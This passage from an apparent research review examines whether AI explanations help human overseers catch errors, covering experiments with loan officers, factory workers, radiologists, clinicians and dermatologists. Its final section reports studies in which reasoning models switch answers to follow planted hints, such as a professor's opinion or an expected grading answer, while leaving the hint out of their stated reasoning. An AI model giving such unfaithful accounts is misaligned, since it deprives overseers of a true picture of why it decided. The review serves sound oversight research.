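| Right decisions in total | 79.75 | 82.5 |

With the explanations, the officers made 2.75 more right decisions, an improvement by the usual measure, but they caught only 6 of the AI's 15 errors, down from 7.5. If they had accepted every recommendation, they would have made 85 right decisions and caught no errors.

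The reason is easy to see in symbols. If the AI is right with probability $p$, and people accept a share $a$ of its right recommendations and a share $b$ of its wrong ones, their accuracy on yes-or-no decisions is

$$p\,a + (1-p)(1-b)$$

With $p = 0.85$, if people accept one percentage point more of the correct recommendations, that offsets accepting nearly six points more of the wrong ones. With $p = 0.95$, it offsets 19 points. So the better the AI, the harder it is to tell from the accuracy of the final decisions whether anybody is catching its errors.

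The exchange may still be worthwhile for some banks. In the example, explanations prevent 4.25 needless rejections of good advice but let 1.5 more errors through. The explanations do more harm than good if a missed error costs the bank more than about 2.8 times as much as a needless rejection.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found a related problem in earlier experiments that seemed to favour explanations. The AI was much more accurate than the people, so anything that made them follow its advice more often would raise their accuracy. In one experiment, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with an AI that gave explanations, but the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time.

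Counting how often people accept wrong advice is an improvement, but the count includes people who would have made the same mistake without any AI. Researchers can identify these cases by asking for an unaided answer first. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) did this in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, with 274 people who identified birds in photographs. The AI was right about 7 of the 12 birds. Its explanations were SHAP highlights on the photograph, two similar photographs from the training data, or those two photographs with SHAP highlights.

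| Explanation | Final accuracy | Switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one | Kept a right answer when the AI was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 66.9% | 41.1% | 88.8% |
| Highlights | 65.5% | 33.1% | 83.7% |
| Similar examples | 65.4% | 49.0% | 79.3% |
| Examples with highlights | 63.4% | 50.4% | 72.7% |

Final accuracy varied by only 3.5 percentage points, but people who saw examples were significantly more likely to abandon a correct answer than people who saw no explanation. In a second task, participants predicted the AI's answers. When the AI was wrong and the explanations were good, people who saw examples predicted its answers much better than people who saw highlights. As in the experiments on New York apartment prices, understanding the model better didn't make people better at resisting its mistakes.

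### The average effect

Haag pooled 33 studies from 27 articles on feature attributions, counterfactuals and example-based explanations. He included only classification tasks, and only experiments in which separate groups worked with and without the explanations, because people who work under several conditions might carry over what they learned from one to the next. He left out studies that gave the explanation only after the task, studies in which people had to guess the model's output, and eight articles for which he couldn't obtain a standard deviation.

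People given AI recommendations with explanations were more accurate than people with no AI by 0.52 standard deviations of participants' accuracy (95% interval 0.28 to 0.76), and more accurate than people given the recommendations alone by 0.09 (95% interval 0.01 to 0.16). If individual scores have a standard deviation of ten percentage points, 0.09 is about one point. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with explanations would do better than about 54% of people who had only the recommendations.

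Even this small gain may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias on criteria such as how researchers assigned people to groups and whether they might have reported results selectively. Explanations added 0.28 standard deviations in studies at high risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and a statistically insignificant 0.05 in those at low risk. Without the four high-risk studies, the overall estimate fell to 0.07 and its interval included zero.

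The type of explanation made no significant difference. The estimates were 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. Only the first was significantly above zero, but the estimates were too uncertain to show that attributions work better than the other types.

When Haag removed five unusual results, most of the variation between studies disappeared and the average hardly moved. This is some evidence that the small positive average does not come from large benefits in some experiments cancelling out large harms in others. Benefits and harms can still cancel out within a single experiment. Haag measured only accuracy, so people could have caught fewer errors even though accuracy rose slightly on average, as at the imaginary bank.

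### When an explanation persuades

Bansal and colleagues designed experiments in which participants would gain little by always accepting the AI's answers. They chose test cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone. It was right on 84% of the beer and book reviews, which participants had to classify as positive or negative, and on 65% of the logic questions, which came from the American law school admission test. Participants earned a bonus for getting more than 90% of the reviews right, which they couldn't do by copying the AI.

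Everyone who worked with the AI saw its answer and confidence level. Some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, this was either words that LIME highlighted or a phrase that a researcher picked out. For the law school questions, it was a short argument for the AI's answer, which a researcher had written or condensed from a textbook.

On all three tasks, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. On the beer reviews, unaided people scored 82%, the AI 84%, and people who saw its answer and confidence 89%. People who also saw the words LIME highlighted to explain the AI's answer scored 88%, and explanations did not significantly improve performance on the other tasks either. On the beer reviews and the law school questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

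This could happen because an explanation of this kind presents only the evidence for the AI's answer, as in Fok and Weld's film review example. More careful explanations didn't solve the problem, since the researcher's phrases did not significantly improve accuracy over LIME's words.

Bansal and colleagues tried to make the explanations less one-sided by also showing the evidence for the second most likely answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their accuracy did not significantly improve.

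Participants could also get a fairly good warning of errors from the AI's confidence score, without reading any explanation. In each set of 50 reviews, seven of the AI's eight errors were among the 25 about which it was less confident.

The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about them, people who saw an explanation of its answer were about 5% more accurate than people who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes on these reviews were obvious to participants, who may have learned to ignore it. They could learn this quickly because they found out after each review whether they had been right. A loan officer may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays, and never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

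### When checking is worth the effort

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that overreliance is a choice, though often an unconscious one, in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from a right answer. If checking an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, the explanation gives them no new reason to check. For example, an AI might estimate the calories in a meal by listing the calories in each ingredient. Checking every item is about as hard as estimating the whole meal.

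They tested this with mazes, much like the one in Fok and Weld's argument about checkable answers. In their first experiment, 340 people decided which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Someone guessing among four exits would match a wrong recommendation only a quarter of the time, compared with half the time on a yes-or-no question, so matches were less likely to be due to chance. Half of the participants saw only the AI's answer. The others also saw its route drawn on the maze, and the route went through a wall whenever the answer was wrong.

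On mazes of 10 by 10 squares, the drawn route made no difference to overreliance, as the researchers had predicted. It didn't help on 25 by 25 mazes either, although they had expected it to. On 50 by 50 mazes, people who saw the route accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers. At that size, checking the route is much less work than solving the maze. In later experiments, overreliance also fell when the explanation was easier to follow and when a right answer paid more.

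This is good evidence that explanations can help people catch errors, and it may explain why so many other experiments found no benefit. But the researchers had built a visible fault into every wrong explanation, and the SHAP values on the loan officer's screen have no such fault to reveal a wrong decision. The theory also has mixed implications for high-stakes work. An officer who answers for bad loans has more reason to check than a participant paid four dollars to solve mazes, but a long queue of files leaves less time for each check.

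### Making people think first

An organisation can try to make people check an AI's recommendations instead of leaving the choice to them. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested *cognitive forcing*, which means designing software so that people have to think before they can rely on the AI. For example, they might have to record their own decision before seeing the AI's recommendation, or wait before receiving its help.

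Cognitive forcing significantly reduced overreliance compared with showing explanations alone. But participants tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least. People with a high *need for cognition*, meaning that they enjoy mental effort, benefited much more from the designs than others did.

According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, the forcing designs also made people accept fewer correct recommendations. This is the reverse of the trade-off at the imaginary bank. If a bank introduced cognitive forcing with an AI that is right most of the time, its officers could catch more errors but be less accurate overall.

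Making people decide first doesn't guarantee that they will read the AI's explanation. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. They gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer, usually with an explanation, and then made a final decision. In one explanation, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the clearly wrong option. Of the participants who received this test and passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed the instruction.

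The AI had agreed with all of them on that case, which probably explains much of the result. Across the experiment, people spent about half as long on their final decision when the AI agreed with them as when it didn't. This is a reasonable way to save time, but if the officer and the AI make the same mistake, she will probably not read the explanation closely enough to notice.

When people disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% if it was wrong, so they could tell the difference to some extent. But among people with no experience of AI who read explanations in full sentences, the figures were 76.7% and 73.3%, so the explanations persuaded them almost as often when the AI was wrong. Spillner and colleagues designed the study to answer other questions and explored these patterns afterwards, so the figures for small groups are only suggestive.

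### Circuit boards and chest X-rays

Most of these experiments used members of the public and unfamiliar or artificial tasks. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that explanations help experts at their own work. It reports two preregistered experiments. In one, 48 workers at a Siemens factory looked for defects in pictures of 200 circuit boards. In the other, 113 radiologists in the United States looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Everyone saw the AI's score from 0 to 100 for each image, and a randomly chosen half of each group also saw a heatmap explaining the score.

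| | Workers, score only | Workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Right AI predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty items that a person identifies as faulty and the share of sound items that she identifies as sound. It rose significantly in both experiments, and neither group took longer to decide.

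In the factory experiment, workers with heatmaps followed more of the AI's correct predictions and overruled more of its wrong ones than workers without them, as supporters of explanations would hope. Almost three quarters of the workers with heatmaps did better than the AI alone, which had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%.

The radiologists also became more accurate with heatmaps, largely by accepting more of the AI's correct predictions. They found the same share of lesions either way, but the figures imply that they correctly cleared about 77% of the healthy X-rays with heatmaps and 68% without. They overruled fewer of the AI's wrong predictions with heatmaps, though Senoner and colleagues do not report a significance test for this difference, so it may be due to chance. Even so, their general conclusion that heatmaps made experts more likely to overrule wrong predictions holds only for the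 factory.

Several features of the factory task probably made checking easier. Each worker had a picture of a faultless board to compare with the one on screen, as is normal practice at Siemens. The heatmap marked places where a board seemed to differ from a faultless one, so a worker could look at the same spot in both pictures and see whether a component was missing. The fault the AI reported was something visible, much like the route through a maze. Workers also had only about ten seconds per board, which left little time to search the whole picture without help.

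Expertise may have mattered less. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory task with people recruited online, heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 percentage points, compared with 7.7 for the factory workers. Radiologists, unlike participants in the factory task, had no lesion-free image of the same patient's lungs for comparison, so they had to interpret the highlighted area themselves.

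Workers who saw only the score knew that the AI had flagged a possible defect, but not where it was. Heatmaps also showed the location, so their benefit may have come more from pointing to the possible defect than from explaining how the AI reached its score. Both factory groups also had the picture of a faultless board, so the experiment can't show whether heatmaps would have helped without it.

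The results on wrong predictions rest on only five AI errors in each experiment, two missed defects or lesions and three false alarms, as calculated from the AI's published accuracy. Many people judged each of these images, but five errors are a small sample of the ways an AI can go wrong.

### Help with two possible answers

A more recent experiment used harder questions and a language model. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, collected questions about general and specialist knowledge, long texts, and whether someone in a conversation was being deceptive. They selected the ones on which OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was least confident, where human help should have been most valuable. Participants saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation written by the model.

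On the 122 questions in the final test, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% unaided to 38.3% with this help, just above the model's own 37.7%. But while accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions where the model's first answer was right, it rose by only 5.3 points, a statistically insignificant gain, on questions the model got wrong. Participants tended to settle on the first answer and discount the second, even when the second was right.

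Showing people two answers may have made it slightly easier for them to disagree with the model, because it gave them a ready-made alternative, but the experiment was too small to distinguish a modest benefit from none. No group saw the two answers without explanations, so the experiment could not measure how much the explanations contributed. The participants were not experts, and specialists might have made better use of the same help.

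Xu and colleagues also measured how often people working alone could have corrected the model. On a larger set of questions, the model was wrong about 31% of the time, but cases where it was wrong and people were right made up only 8.9% of the set. So for most of the model's errors, doubting its answer would not have been enough, because people didn't know the right one.

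## What explanations do for doctors' decisions

Much of the best evidence about qualified overseers comes from medicine, where researchers can test doctors on the kind of decision they make at work. Some of these experiments included no explanations but show how large a problem explanations would have to solve. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious mammograms looked, using the standard scale. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

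| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists gave a wrong rating more often than a right one when the suggestion was wrong. These figures don't measure how well the radiologists would have rated the same mammograms alone. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) treats single studies and simulated readings of this kind as a signal that needs confirmation.

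Experience made more of a difference in another experiment, which did compare readings with and without AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels. Of the scans on which the AI wrongly reported an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable without the AI but only 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable both times. That result comes from only 30 readings per group, so it's weak evidence that experts aren't swayed by the AI's false findings. Experts may also find a false aneurysm fairly easy to dismiss, because they can look at the marked vessel and recognise a harmless variation.

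### Heatmaps that showed the fault

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) is the largest test of whether explanations protect doctors from a faulty AI. In the study, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a long-term lung disease) was a cause.

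Everyone began with two patients and no AI, which gave a baseline. Six patients followed with AI predictions, and a randomly chosen half of the participants also saw a heatmap over the X-ray. For three of the six patients the predictions came from a standard model, and for the other three from a model that the researchers had biased on purpose. The trial's registration, the University of Michigan's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, describes three versions of the bias, of which each participant saw one:

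- The model always gave a high likelihood of pneumonia if the patient was 80 or older.
- It always gave a high likelihood of heart failure if the patient's body mass index was 30 or more.
- It always gave a high likelihood of COPD if the researchers had applied a certain filter to the X-ray.

Predictions for the other two diagnoses did not change. The table shows each change from the 73.0% baseline, with its 95% confidence interval and the implied accuracy.

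| What clinicians saw | Change in percentage points | Implied accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard AI | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | 75.9% |
| Standard AI with heatmap | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) | 77.4% |
| Biased AI | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | 61.7% |
| Biased AI with heatmap | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) | 63.9% |

Clinicians did slightly worse when they saw the biased predictions without heatmaps, so the 9.1-point fall with heatmaps is not evidence that the heatmaps did harm, though it can look that way when quoted alone. Jabbour and colleagues estimated the difference at 2.3 points in favour of the heatmaps, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so they can't rule out a modest benefit or a small harm. Even a 7.2-point benefit would have recovered less than two thirds of the accuracy lost to the biased model.

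Without heatmaps, accuracy fell mainly because clinicians became worse at recognising when a patient did not have a condition, according to The Hospitalist, a medical news publication. This is consistent with the biased models' tendency to report diseases too readily.

The researchers had tried to make the fault obvious. The university's own account, Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, gives the example of a heatmap that highlighted low bone density in patients over 80. Bone density is a clue to age but has no bearing on whether a patient has pneumonia. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team expected participants to notice the model was behaving incorrectly and stop relying on it.

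Difficult cases can't fully explain why they didn't, because clinicians who ignored the biased model should have stayed near 73%. A better explanation is that the warning was obvious only to clinicians who knew how to read it. They had to see that the colours lay over bone rather than lung, realise that a model can use bone to estimate age, and conclude that this prediction was worthless. A clinician who has never heard of such shortcuts might take the same picture for a slightly imprecise map of the lungs. The participants treat patients and are not specialists in reading X-rays, and Jabbour and her colleagues acknowledged that other clinicians might have understood the heatmaps better.

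Training may help, but it probably isn't enough. Sánchez describes a trial in which physicians trained in AI literacy were still misled by a model's erroneous advice. The hospital could also tell clinicians that the model overdiagnoses pneumonia in people over 80, so they wouldn't have to infer it themselves. But somebody has to discover the bias first, and a team that has discovered it would do better to repair the model.

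### Explanations in dermatologists' own terms

If clinicians can't interpret a heatmap, a system could give its reasons in the vocabulary they already use. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) built such a system to distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. Dermatologists look for established characteristics to tell the two apart, such as an irregular network of pigment. The researchers trained a neural network on images in which dermatologists had marked these characteristics, so that it could name the ones it detected and show where they were.

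The network learns to detect the characteristics during training, so this is not a typical post-hoc method. Chanda and colleagues chose it because, with a heatmap, the doctor has to guess what the model detected in the highlighted area. They also had reason to try something new because participants in the only earlier large study of explanations for such images had mostly ignored the explanations.

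In one study, dermatologists diagnosed images without help, then with an AI's diagnosis, and then with its diagnosis and explanation. Their accuracy rose from 66.2% to 72.3% with the AI's diagnosis, and adding the explanation did not significantly improve it further. But the explanations significantly increased the dermatologists' confidence in their own diagnoses and their trust in the system, so surveying them without testing their accuracy would have made the explanations seem more useful for diagnosis than they were.

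The second study had a better result. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images, first with only the AI's diagnosis and later with explanations as well. Their balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, a statistically significant increase. With 16 images, 2.8 percentage points is less than half an image per dermatologist. Individual results varied, with 34 dermatologists doing better with explanations, 20 doing worse and 22 doing the same.

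The classifier is one of several differences that could explain why only the later study found an improvement. The 2024 version had learned only from images with marked characteristics, which limited how well it diagnosed new images, so the researchers added a layer that also learned from unmarked images. This may have made the diagnoses more useful, but it may also have weakened the connection between the diagnosis and the characteristics shown on the screen.

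The order of the phases may also have contributed. In the 2025 study, the dermatologists saw explanations on images they had already diagnosed once, and a second look can help by itself. The two studies may also barely disagree, because an effect this small can easily be statistically significant in one sample and not in another.

The 2025 study tracked the dermatologists' eyes, mostly by webcam, with a more precise device for a group of 25. The researchers counted fixations, the moments when a person's gaze rests on one spot, and took a higher number as a sign of mental effort. Dermatologists made more fixations when a lesion was complex and when they disagreed with the system's diagnosis, so they seem to have worked harder on the cases that most called for it. But this happened both with and without explanations, so it doesn't show that reading the explanations produced the gain in accuracy.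 The gain also doesn't show that the dermatologists caught more of the system's mistakes.

Neurosurgeons gained almost nothing from explanations when grading gliomas, a type of brain tumour. In 2024, Jin and colleagues reported that 35 neurosurgeons were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also had an explanation. The small gain from explanations resembles the 2024 melanoma result and the small average effect in Haag's pooled studies.

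### When the explanation itself is wrong

All these experiments assume that the explanation is a fair account of the model. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when it isn't. Its system recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes and explains each dose with a method related to SHAP that also scores pairs of features, such as the last dose and the blood sugar that followed it.

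Eight clinicians recommended doses for 40 patients under three conditions, at least a week apart. The researchers compared their recommendations with the doses a panel of specialists had chosen.

| | No AI | AI dose | AI dose with explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average error, in units of insulin | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| Clinicians' confidence, out of 10 | 7.18 | 7.79 | 8.49 |

The error with explanations was not significantly smaller than with the AI's dose alone. Compared with working without AI, junior clinicians, with one to three years' experience, improved the most, while senior clinicians hardly changed. Confidence rose in both groups.

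For ten cases, the researchers then replaced the real explanations with false ones without telling the clinicians. They shuffled the features and their contributions at random and had experts check that none of the results happened to make medical sense. The benefit of the explanations shrank and in some cases reversed, most of all for the junior clinicians.

This was a pilot with eight clinicians and ten cases, and its meaning is less clear than it first appears. The AI's recommended dose was still on the screen, and only the reasons were nonsense. A clinician who noticed the nonsense and moved away from a good dose might have ended up further from the specialists' answer than one who noticed nothing and kept it. The benefit score also combined the accuracy of the dose with the clinician's confidence, so it could fall because clinicians had become more doubtful, which would have been a sensible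 reaction. The test does show that clinicians respond to an explanation's content and not merely to its presence.

The method behind the genuine explanations raises a further problem, because He and colleagues adjusted it to stop producing reasons that contradicted medical knowledge. They asked three specialists to criticise the explanations and turned the criticism into constraints. In one case, a patient's lunchtime insulin had fallen from 6 units to 3 and his blood sugar after lunch had risen. The original explanation counted this as a reason for a lower dose. The specialists knew that it should count towards a higher one, and the explanation agreed with them after the researchers added a constraint.

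The constraint changed the explanation but not the dosing model. If the model had treated the rise in blood sugar as a reason for less insulin, the original explanation revealed a dangerous fault that the corrected one hid. The share of explanation items that the specialists judged correct in every respect rose from 52.5% to 74.3%, but these ratings measure plausibility and can't show which explanation was faithful to the model. A doctor who relies on such explanations may be checking the recommendation against medical knowledge that somebody has already written into them.

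### How the advice is worded

An organisation can also change how a system words its advice without adding an explanation. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, tested this with 438 clinicians and 516 members of the public. Participants read eight summaries of calls to an invented crisis line, each about a man in a mental-health emergency, and decided whether to send medical help or the police. The researchers told them to choose the police only if they thought the man might become violent. His race, and whether the summary mentioned that he was Muslim, varied randomly.

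Some participants had no AI. The others had advice from a language model, either an unbiased one or one that the researchers had trained to suggest the police more often for Black and Muslim men. Some of those with advice got a recommendation to call for either police or medical help. The rest saw a flag only on calls that carried a risk of violence, and decided for themselves how to respond.

Without AI, neither group of participants chose to call the police more often for Black or Muslim men. With recommendations from the biased model, the odds that a clinician would call the police were 1.54 times as high for a Black man as for a white man. For example, if clinicians called the police for 30% of white men, they would do so for about 40% of Black men. The odds ratio for Muslim men was 1.49. With flags from the same biased model, neither difference was statistically significant.

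The effect on whether clinicians followed the model was even clearer. The odds that they would call the police were 2.82 times as high when the biased model recommended it as when it didn't. If the model only flagged a risk, the odds ratio was 0.87, which is indistinguishable from no influence.

Adam and colleagues suggest that a flag leaves people enough room to use their own judgement. It may also reduce the influence of good advice. With the unbiased model, the ratio for clinicians was 2.74 for recommendations and 1.57 for flags, so they still responded to flags but apparently gave them less weight. A hospital with an accurate model could therefore lose some of the model's benefit by using flags instead of recommendations. The summaries stated race and religion outright, which may have put participants on their guard, and the researchers accept that a name or an accent might have brought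 out participants' existing prejudices.

This experiment is relevant to what a hospital should try first, although it didn't test explanations. Its participants resisted a biased system without learning anything about how it worked, while the heatmaps in the respiratory-failure study showed the bias and made little difference. Because the two experiments used different tasks, they can't show that wording generally works better than explanation. They do suggest that an overseer's independence depends partly on whether the software leaves her a decision to make.

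### The quality of the imaging studies

These experiments are among the better ones in the field. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, searched five databases and found 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. They rejected 90 other papers at the last stage because no health professional had helped evaluate the explanations, a common omission in this research. Only 12 of the 51 studies appeared in journals written mainly for practising clinicians.

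In some studies in the review, clinicians took part only by rating how useful a heatmap looked, with nothing to compare it with. These ratings can show which explanations doctors like, but they provide no evidence about doctors' decisions.

Ud Din and colleagues call the evidence methodologically fragile. They rated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as at high risk of bias, however careful it was otherwise, and any study with ten to nineteen as at moderate risk at best. They admit that these limits are somewhat arbitrary, and having few participants makes a result imprecise rather than biased. But the rule is a useful reminder of how small some studies are. The insulin study had eight clinicians and the aneurysm study had nine readers, so both would be rated at high risk.

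In several of the review's studies, explanations that show similar cases or name medical concepts were associated with both better decisions and better opinions of the system. Heatmaps and other feature attributions more often improved only the opinions. This pattern would fit the contrast between the 2025 melanoma study and the respiratory-failure study, but it is tentative, and Haag's pooled results don't confirm it.

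### From vignettes to patients

Researchers who want to study errors have to supply enough of them, so their systems fail far more often than a hospital would tolerate. Dratsch and colleagues made three suggestions in ten wrong in the main part of their experiment, and the biased model supplied half of the AI predictions in the respiratory-failure study. Whether AI helped or harmed the clinicians on average depends almost entirely on this choice. If a share $q$ of patients resembles those who received biased predictions, the average change in accuracy with heatmaps is

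$$4.4\,(1-q) - 9.1\,q$$

Clinicians lose about 2.4 percentage points when $q$ is one half, as in the experiment, but gain about 3.7 when it is 5%. They break even when $q$ is roughly one patient in three with heatmaps, or one in five without them. The difference between those two shares is only illustrative, because the results behind it were not significantly different.

The calculation assumes that clinicians would react to each biased prediction in the same way however rare such predictions were. They might react worse to rare ones, because a doctor who has accepted two hundred sensible predictions in a row has less reason to be suspicious and study the next heatmap than one who sees a strange result every other time. Averages also don't show which patients the errors affect. A model that overdiagnoses pneumonia only in people over 80 could improve a hospital's overall accuracy while making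 diagnosis worse for nearly all of its oldest patients.

Other differences could make real decisions safer than the experiments suggest. A doctor on a ward can examine the patient again, order another test or ask a radiologist, while a participant reading a vignette has only a fixed set of facts. Treating a real patient may also make the doctor more careful than someone completing an online survey, but she may have less time. At Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai, which introduced the insulin system in December 2022, clinicians have to click a button to see the reasons for a dose. A busy doctor can skip this step, whereas experiments put the explanation in front of the participants assigned to see it.

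He and colleagues measured how those explanations affected decisions about patients' records, not the health of patients whom the system helped to treat. Large trials in real care have so far provided much better evidence about AI support than about explanations. Sánchez describes a Swedish breast screening trial of 105,934 women, in which AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists. AI support also reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Cancers found between screenings were no more common with AI support (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76 with standard reading), so the lower workload doesn't seem to have led to more missed cancers.

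In a trial of 685 people having a colonoscopy, doctors found adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of patients when software flagged possible growths during the examination, compared with 40.4% without it. The doctor can look directly at what the software has marked, so its suggestions are unusually easy to check.

Both trials compared AI support with ordinary practice, so they can't show whether explanations would have added anything. They show that doctors can benefit from AI in real care, and that the large drops in performance in experiments with planted errors are a poor guide to AI's average effect. Those experiments are more informative about what happens when the AI is wrong and a hospital needs an overseer.

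Routine use of AI may also weaken overseers' own skills. Sánchez cites a study in which doctors' adenoma detection rate in colonoscopies done without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they began using AI in others. The study compared results before and after AI was introduced, so something else could have caused the fall. If AI did cause it, doctors would gradually lose some of the skill they need to notice its mistakes, and an experiment that tests them on a few dozen cases would not detect the loss.

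## Explanations written by language models

In most of these experiments, a separate method generated the explanation of the model's decision, but a language model can write its own. A bank might give one a full loan application and receive a paragraph recommending approval because the applicant has worked for the same employer for six years and has few debts. The loan officer would probably find this easier to read than two SHAP values of +0.15. But the stated reasons don't necessarily match the computation that produced the recommendation. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, warns that an unfaithful explanation can give people unjustified confidence and hide a model's failures.

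Many recent systems are *reasoning models*, which developers train to write out a long chain of thought before answering. Such a model can give two accounts of one decision, one in its chain of thought and one in its final answer, and the human overseer may see only the final answer.

### Planting a reason

Researchers can't look up a language model's real reasons and compare them with the text. As *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) points out, the process inside the model may be extremely complex and difficult to determine. The standard test therefore plants a reason and checks whether the text mentions it:

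1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to one of the wrong answers.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how often the stated reasoning in those cases mentions the hint.

In a loan decision, the hint could be a note in the file saying that the branch manager expects the loan to be approved. Without the note, the model recommends refusal. With it, the model recommends approval and cites the applicant's steady income. The loan officer can confirm that the income is steady, but it was just as steady when the model recommended refusal, so it can't be what changed the recommendation.

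*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) established a test of whether a model's stated reasoning mentions what influenced its answer. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Turpin and colleagues gave models cues by attributing an answer to an authority, or by arranging the worked examples so that the positions of their answers followed a pattern. The models changed their answers to match the cues without mentioning them in their reasoning.

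Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, applied the test to two reasoning models in 2025, using six types of hint. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so an explanation could look thorough and still be incomplete. Anthropic also studied reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers. When this training led models to exploit hints more often, they still mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

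Young then tested 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions on academic subjects. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. He asked another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to judge whether the reasoning in each case acknowledged the hint, and it found that 69.7% did. The rate ranged from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best. It had almost no relationship to the models' size, which is more evidence against the idea that smaller models are easier to understand. The type of hint made a large difference:

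| What the hint said | Reasoning that acknowledged it |
| --- | --- |
| You chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| (Formatting that appeared to contain the answer key) | 69.9% |
| The automatic grading system expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Somebody obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

The branch manager's note resembles the professor's opinion, which the models often left out of their reasoning. Young's sixth hint moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, but this rarely changed the models' answers.

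These rates are higher than Anthropic's, even for the same model. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice its earlier 39%. He suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since, and that his judge applied a broader definition of acknowledgement. The rate also depends heavily on the choice of judge. For the hint that gave a professor's opinion, the rate rose from 53.9% to 97.3% under a second procedure, which first searched the text for phrases such as "the professor believes". The judge, which gave the lower figure, had to assess whether the reasoning depended on the hint, and a text can mention the professor but base its answer on a different argument. An officer who read such a text would know about the professor's opinion but not that it had determined the answer.

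By a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their chains of thought but only about 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young interprets this gap as models suppressing what they had recognised, but his instructions asked them only to select one answer, so they had little reason to mention the hint again. Either way, an overseer who saw only the final answers would have missed most of the mentions.

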